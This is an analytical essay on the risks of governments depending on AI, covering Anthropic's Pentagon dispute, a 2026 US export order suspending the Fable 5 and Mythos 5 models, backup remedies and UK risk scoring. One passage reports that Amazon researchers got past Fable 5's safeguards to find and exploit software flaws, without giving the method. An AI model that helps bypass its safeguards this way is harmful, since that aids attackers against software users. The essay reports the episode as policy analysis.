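The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

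### The June restriction on foreign access

The second withdrawal of 2026 was shorter and much more sudden. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general release. Anthropic had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work.

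Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the order didn't apply. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to look for software flaws and write code to exploit them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials, who feared that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

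On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and that access began to return the next day. Foreign users of Fable 5 had by then been without it for nearly three weeks.

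Anthropic changed the returning version slightly, adding filters that block the Amazon method in most cases, and admitted that they might also stop harmless requests more often, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Users who trigger the filters get a weaker model.

Some organisations may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Many products send their users' requests to an AI model in the background, and some automatically switch to the newest version. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model and advises companies to check which of their internal tools and workflows use Fable 5. A ministry's list of its own AI contracts would not show a model used inside somebody else's product.

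One withdrawal took much longer than the other, partly because of where the models ran. The Pentagon's copies of Claude were outside Anthropic's control and kept working for months after the President's order. Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5 and could end it the same day.

### What allied governments said

Allied governments seem to have said almost nothing in public about their exposure to the June order, which Anthropic said made no exception for allies. On 22 June, the tenth day of the restriction, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published their appeal to business leaders, which included advice to use more AI in defence. At the time, American rules barred citizens of four of the five countries from two models that companies were using for such defensive work. The appeal named no model or company, as the Vietnamese news site Soha pointed out.

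The allies may have had little to report, since the order affected two new models and lasted less than three weeks. They may also have preferred not to criticise Washington or advertise a weakness. The public can't tell whether any British, Canadian or Australian agency had to stop work. Allies also can't easily predict the next order, because it is unclear how export controls apply to AI. Reddie points out that these controls were meant for goods and information that cross borders, whereas a hosted model stays in the United States while people abroad use it.

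The closest official British analysis is the chapter on dominant technology companies in the UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis (from page 36). The Chronic Risks Analysis warns that relying on a few providers creates operational, financial and security weaknesses. It reports that two companies controlled 70 to 90% of the British cloud market in 2023, and that customers can feel locked in. It also notes that the wealth of dominant companies helps them develop AI models, which "concentrates AI risk".

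The example mitigations are mostly about competition. They include new powers for the competition regulator, an inquiry into cloud services, and an ambition to have a British technology company worth a trillion dollars by 2035. Competition may make it cheaper to switch suppliers, but it doesn't give a hospital a backup system if its first one stops. The possible futures officials consider include companies threatening to leave the country to get lower taxes and lighter regulation, but not a foreign government ordering a company to cut Britain off, although the United States did this within a year of the analysis.

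### When the link fails

Armed forces can lose access to an AI model even when it is running normally in a distant data centre. An enemy who jams a satellite link cuts off everyone who relies on that link, however many suppliers they have. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations, with jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes. Four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos, helped fund the report, and some of them would benefit from sales of AI that works offline. The prediction is still reasonable, because armies have long jammed one another's communications.

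An unreliable link can be more dangerous than one that has failed completely. If a commander's map loses its connection for half an hour but keeps showing the last known positions, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h could be 30 km from its symbol. If the screen had gone blank, the commander would have known to ask for a report by radio.

The usual solution to a lost link is to run a smaller model on the vehicle, drone or laptop itself. This model is generally less capable than one in a data centre, and it can't use information that other units collect after the link fails. Daniels suggests that such AI could keep tracking targets after losing contact with its operator. But this reduces human control, because the operator can't correct a mistake or call off an attack. Daniels recommends clarifying who has authority over these systems and testing them in battlefield conditions that were absent from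 their training.

### What the remedies cost

Governments have three main remedies for a sudden loss of service, and none of them works against every cause.

| Cause | Several suppliers | A model on government hardware | Practised manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Helps if they don't share a host | Helps, though local machines also fail | Helps |
| Shared flaw | Helps if the models make different mistakes | No help, because every copy has the flaw | Helps if someone notices the flaw |
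| Withdrawal | Helps if the replacement is ready | Buys time with an ageing model | Helps |
| Lost communications | No help | Helps if the hardware is with the unit | Helps if the work doesn't need the link |

Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic. He was mainly worried that a single model might fall behind its rivals, but using several suppliers also protects against one of them withdrawing its service. It does make more work for staff, who must test and secure each model and adapt their prompts to it. A contract with a second supplier is little use if certification starts only when the first supplier leaves. The ministry would do better to send the second model some real work every day, so that staff find out early if it stops working.

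Two suppliers may also depend on the same company, such as a cloud host. Suppose two cloud companies each host 40% of AI services, and many small ones host the rest. Two AI suppliers picked at random would have about a one in three chance of sharing a host. With three suppliers, the chance that at least two share a host is about 70%. Two American suppliers are also subject to the same US export rules, which matters more to Britain or Australia than to the Pentagon.

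A chip shortage wouldn't stop models that are already running, but if one supplier failed, it could stop another from taking on the extra work. If two equally large suppliers each use 70% of their capacity and one fails, total demand is 140% of what the other can handle. A ministry that plans to switch suppliers in an emergency needs a contract that reserves capacity for it, and reserved capacity costs money even when nobody uses it.

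Running a model on government hardware protects against a supplier that switches off its service, but the government has to buy the machines, employ people to run them, and find a supplier willing to hand over a copy. That copy can't improve because, as the California court explained, developers train a new model to replace Claude rather than updating it like ordinary software. A government that loses its supplier is therefore left with its old model while its rivals get better ones.

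Manual work is the only remedy that could help with all four causes, but replacing the whole system with readers would be very expensive. The triage office would need 150 readers to get through 30,000 messages a day. Six readers can get through 1,200, so the office can decide in advance which messages they would read if the system stopped, for example those from its most valuable sources, and have them practise. One day of practice a month would take about 5% of the readers' time. If the system kept running in the background on those days, the office could also compare the system's rankings with what the readers found.

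The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel in March could do so partly because they had worked that way until recently. That familiarity may fade. One US official told DefenseScoop that staff are not allowed to bring a product into the office unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official reasonably wants staff to learn a new skill, but they would also need to produce some work without AI to keep the old one.

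## How the risk is ranked against others

Second suppliers, government-owned hardware and regular manual practice help guard against AI failures, but they cost money that a government could spend on flood defences or vaccines. Officials choose between these uses by comparing how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. Dependence on AI is difficult to compare this way because hardly anyone has estimated the likelihood or the harm of such failures.

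### How British officials score a risk

Officials plot the risks in the National Risk Register on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. To add the power cut that followed the grid operator's bad demand forecast, they would first write a reasonable worst-case scenario. An official description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that this stops them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. For the power cut, the scenario might be ten days of severe cold in which the model underestimates demand every day and the neighbouring grids have no power to spare.

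Next they would estimate the scenario's likelihood, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines as the chance of it happening at least once in the assessment period. That period is five years for an unintended power cut and two years for attacks.

They would then score the impact in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score, so a failure that costs little money can still score high if it stops ambulances. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessment, and the two scores give the risk its place on the matrix. The UK Government used these bands in 2026:

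| Score | Likelihood over the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power outage is less likely but also scores 5 for impact. Officials may move a risk on the matrix after studying it more closely. In 2026 they raised the impact of a loss of drinking water to 5 because analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. Nobody has published a similar analysis of what would happen if a widely used AI service stopped.

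The labels for likelihood scores can be confusing because they differ between sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls a 5 to 25% chance "highly unlikely", while the UK Government's guide to the register calls the same band "high". Intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for a 10 to 20% chance, which is high for a national emergency.

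### Why AI is not on the matrix

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when officials described its risks as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). They now list it as a chronic risk, so it gets no score and no place on the matrix. In the Chronic Risks Analysis, the UK Government explains that traditional, probabilistic assessment is less effective for chronic risks because of their "systemic and enduring nature". Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the 26 chronic risks interact with one another and with acute risks.

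This makes sense for AI as a whole. Analysts can estimate the chance of a flood because it is fairly clear what counts as a flood and when it ends. AI changes many other risks at once and is not itself an event, so a single likelihood for all its effects would mean very little.

The argument is weaker for particular failures that AI causes. Climate change is a chronic risk too, but the floods and heatwaves it worsens have their own scores in the register. Officials could likewise leave the general AI trend in the Chronic Risks Analysis and score specific failures in the register, such as a week-long outage at a company whose model runs in hundreds of public services.

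Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the National Risk Register hasn't scored failures caused by dependence on AI, because it does score "digital resilience failure", the new entry based on the global IT outage of 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the register puts that entry's likelihood between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. The matrix appears to place it in the middle of both ranges, at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. A score this rough can still be useful because, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* points out, the register is a planning tool and not a prediction.

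Read broadly, this entry might cover the collapse of a big AI supplier. The UK Government's guide introduces the entry with the remark that advances in technology and AI "have made us all reliant on technologies and systems that have vulnerabilities". This remark doesn't separate dependence on AI from dependence on computers in general.

AI can also affect the matrix indirectly. At every update, departments must show how chronic risks such as AI make acute risks worse. A department could raise the impact rating of a power outage because control rooms no longer have people who can forecast demand by hand. In the guide's own example of AI changing a risk, AI makes hacking attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out.

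### The question in Parliament

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked in a written parliamentary question whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no. He wrote that the government keeps all risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

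The next edition came out on 14 July. The Cabinet Office announced seven new risks, including interference in elections and cyber attacks on water and police systems. It did not name loss of control of AI as one of them, and AI remained a chronic risk.

A specialist department may well be the best place to study loss of control, but a government that has to divide money between AI and floods needs to score both on the same scale. Jarvis didn't say whether the AI register uses the national scale, and he gave no scores from the register.

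Darren Jones, who presented the 2026 register to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, had criticised the 2023 edition while in opposition. According to Tech Monitor, he complained that it "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it.

Ministers sometimes estimate AI risks outside the register. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack similar to the Medicare breach, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He gave no time period, but a "likely" risk would get the register's top likelihood score.

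### Scenarios without probabilities

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five possible futures, built from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, what happens to jobs, and how far countries cooperate. In the mildest future, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In another, AI pushes people "out of the loop" for most tasks. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

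Officials deliberately gave no likelihoods for these futures. They distinguish risk from uncertainty, which they believe more data and calculated probabilities cannot resolve. Instead, they want policymakers to test plans against each future. For example, the triage office plans for its six readers to cover the most valuable sources if its AI stops. This could work in the mildest future, but there may be no readers left in the one where people are out of the loop. The office learns that its plan depends on keeping readers and can act on that without knowing which future is more likely.

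The scenarios are less useful for deciding how much to spend. If keeping the readers costs £500,000 a year and helps in only one of the five futures, the office needs at least a rough idea of how likely that future is.

The Government Office for Science names "human dependence on AI" among the risks that could do significant harm even if AI improves only modestly. It also lists AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI outside human control, the two dangers that intelligence agencies discuss most. But dependence is not one of the six uncertainties. The closest is adoption, which covers how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it. Adoption doesn't measure dependence, because an office could use AI widely and give it a lot of autonomy while its staff could still do the work by hand.

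### Seventeen American assessments

American agencies assessed AI's risks to infrastructure sector by sector, but nearly all of them left out the numbers needed to rank those risks. In its December 2024 audit, GAO checked all 17 assessments that agencies had submitted under President Biden's order against six criteria. The assessments covered 16 sectors, with a separate one for elections.

| What the assessment should do | How many of the 17 did it |
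|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify the risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk by combining likelihood and impact | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

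Only one assessment estimated how likely its risks were. The others mostly described what could go wrong and how bad it would be, so a reader couldn't tell which failure to prevent first. This also made it harder to match remedies to risks. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but didn't name any of them.

The agencies' failure to fully assess likelihood was understandable, since they had 90 days, the technology kept changing, and there was little historical data. Most of them also followed a DHS template that didn't include likelihood. DHS added percentages or rankings to the template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still didn't fully cover likelihood.

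By February 2026, DHS had postponed its improved guidance by two years, to 31 March 2027, according to GAO's record of its recommendation. A review of federal infrastructure policy, prompted by a March 2025 executive order, had paused the work. DHS didn't expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and agencies would then need time to act on it.

GAO's criteria also have a gap, because an agency might meet all six and still overlook a system that gives wrong answers. The criteria define likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, and impact as the harm from unauthorised access to information, unauthorised changes to it, or the loss of information or systems. These definitions work well for hacking and fairly well for outages. They fit the power cut badly, because nobody had tampered with the demand forecast and the model never went offline.

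### A rank that depends on an unmeasured number

Better guidance would not have given the agencies the missing data. Suppose older weather records show that such severe cold comes in about one winter in ten, a yearly chance of 10%. A power cut also requires the model to fail, the control room to accept its forecast, and the neighbouring grids to be short of power. If all three happen every time it gets that cold, the yearly likelihood of the power cut is 10%. If they coincide only one time in 20, the likelihood is 0.5%.

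The expected yearly loss is the cost multiplied by the yearly likelihood, which gives the average loss per year over a very long time. For the power cut, it is between £5 million and £100 million. The table compares this with three other hypothetical risks that have a longer record.

| Risk | Cost if it happens | Yearly likelihood | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | £600 million | 10% | £60 million |
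| Port closure | £500 million | 6% | £30 million |
| Pipeline rupture | £750 million | 2% | £15 million |
| Power cut involving AI | £1 billion | 0.5 to 10% | £5 million to £100 million |

The power cut ranks last at the low estimate and first at the high one. Officials who think AI is overhyped and officials who fear it could both defend their rankings, because nobody has measured the number they disagree about. The score in the register's matrix also depends on the estimate used. Over five years, a yearly likelihood of 0.5% becomes 2.5%, which scores 3, while 10% becomes 41%, which scores 5.

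Waiting for more experience would take too long. Even if the true likelihood of a power cut were 10% a year, there would be a 35% chance of going ten years without one. That chance would fall below 5% only over 29 years, and the operator would have replaced the model many times by then.

Testing each part of the failure separately is much faster. Engineers can run the model on weather data from past cold spells. Managers can include wrong forecasts in an exercise and count how many the control room accepts, and they can ask the neighbouring grids who supplies their forecasts. Suppose these tests show that the model fails in half of all severe cold spells, that staff then accept its forecast 40% of the time, and that the neighbours are short in half of those cases. The yearly likelihood of a power cut is then 10% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%, and the expected loss is £10 million. The power cut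 would rank just below the pipeline. The estimate is still rough, but officials could debate particular test results rather than their general feelings about AI.

### What growing dependence does to the score

A risk can also grow when the AI's reliability doesn't change. Suppose the yearly likelihood of a bad forecast in severe cold stays at 2%, the cold lasts ten days, and each day of power cuts costs £100 million. Six forecasters need a day to replace the model's forecast with their own, three need five days, and a single forecaster can't do it before the cold ends.

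| Forecasters left | Days of power cuts | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | £100 million | £2 million |
| 3 | 5 | £500 million | £10 million |
| 1 | 10 | £1 billion | £20 million |

The expected loss rises tenfold because five people left. If the supplier then made the model twice as reliable, the expected loss would fall to £10 million, which is still five times what it was with a full team. A company that tracked only the model's accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

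The matrix would show little of this. A 2% yearly likelihood is about 10% over five years, which scores 4 in every row. Infosecurity Magazine reports costs of hundreds of millions of pounds for a "moderate" impact, so £1 billion would probably count as "significant", one step higher. The impact rating would rise only if somebody rewrote the scenario after the forecasters had left.

In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that officials should assess vulnerability as well as likelihood for the register's acute risks, by looking at what safeguards exist, how well they work, and how fast the danger arrives. This approach would suit dependence on AI especially well. The grid company can only guess how often its model will fail, but it can count its forecasters today and time how long they take to do the job by hand.

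### The case for adopting AI faster

US defence leaders think adopting AI too slowly is the more serious danger. They say this in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which also requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release.

The best argument for adopting AI quickly is that losing a war would do far more damage than an AI failure. Suppose losing a war would cost $1 trillion, and adopting AI a year earlier lowers the chance of losing one that year by a tenth of a percentage point. Adopting it earlier is then worth $1 billion on average. If haste also adds a 10% chance of an AI failure that costs $1 billion, the expected cost is only $100 million. On these numbers, the Pentagon should hurry, even though a serious failure is fairly likely.

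Waiting to adopt AI also means relying longer on older methods, which kill people too. Better software might have caught the outdated intelligence that seems to have led to the strike on the school in Minab. Attackers are also already adopting AI. If the Five Eyes agencies are right that AI will transform hacking within months, a defender that spends two years testing its own AI will face automated attacks before it can use that AI.

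A model that takes a year to test is already out of date when it is approved. Some faults appear only in use, as Maven's did in Ukraine, and an army that starts using AI in peacetime has time to find them before a war.

### The case for slower adoption

The trillion-dollar calculation assumes that hurried adoption makes an army stronger. If the AI fails when the enemy changes its behaviour, the army may be weaker in the first weeks of a war than it would have been with its old methods, and early adoption would then raise the chance of losing. Even if the effect is positive, its size matters, and nobody has measured that either. If a year's head start lowers the chance of defeat by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it is worth $100 million, the same as the expected cost of the failure.

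Adopting AI too late is also easier to undo than losing experienced analysts. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models in about six months, so an army that buys a good model late can catch up fairly quickly, but it can't train experienced analysts in that time. This is a reason to keep the analysts when it's unclear which course is better. Supporters of faster adoption could reply that learning to use AI well also takes years, which is probably true of targeting but less true of drafting reports.

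Competition with China doesn't settle how this risk should rank against others. If China rushes unreliable AI into its forces, the United States gains nothing by copying the mistake. If both sides rely on rushed systems, a crisis is also more dangerous for both, because each has less time to find out whether an apparent attack was an error.

Part of this dispute would disappear if armed forces treated adopting AI and depending on it as separate decisions. For dependence, when an office drops its old method matters more than when it installs the new one. The Pentagon could install a new model in 30 days and still keep enough people who can work without it. That would give up some of the staff savings that are a large part of Maven's appeal, but it would keep most of the speed, because having those analysts available doesn't slow anything down.

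### Evidence that would compare the two

A military exercise could test both positions at once. Two similar headquarters would fight the same opponent, one using the newest model and the other using a model tested for six months. The opponent could change its tactics. Halfway through, the organisers would switch off the AI without warning. They would record how fast each headquarters made decisions, how many targets it got wrong, how many it missed, and how well it did after the switch-off. They would then repeat the exercise with the models swapped, in case one team was better.

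If the headquarters with the newest model did better in the first half and no worse in the second, that would be strong evidence for the Pentagon's position. If it led in the first half but its performance collapsed in the second, it would have gained its lead by becoming dependent on the AI, and commanders would have to judge how likely they were to lose the AI in a real war.

The Pentagon could also count the faults that testers find. If they find ten serious faults in the first month and one in the next five months, six months is too long. If they are still finding several faults a month at the end, 30 days is much too short. For comparison, the Pentagon would need a record of the faults that soldiers find after delivery.

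The US military may already have useful data from Iran, where its forces used Maven. Investigators could compare the error rate for targets that Maven proposed with the rate for targets that people found themselves, provided they allowed for differences in difficulty. They could also check whether errors were more common on the days staff approved the most targets.

Near misses would provide evidence from outside the armed forces. The British government said in October 2026 that it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that only the victims, the operators of essential services, might have to report incidents. Such a rule would not have revealed the Medicare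 breach, because the victim didn't know about it.
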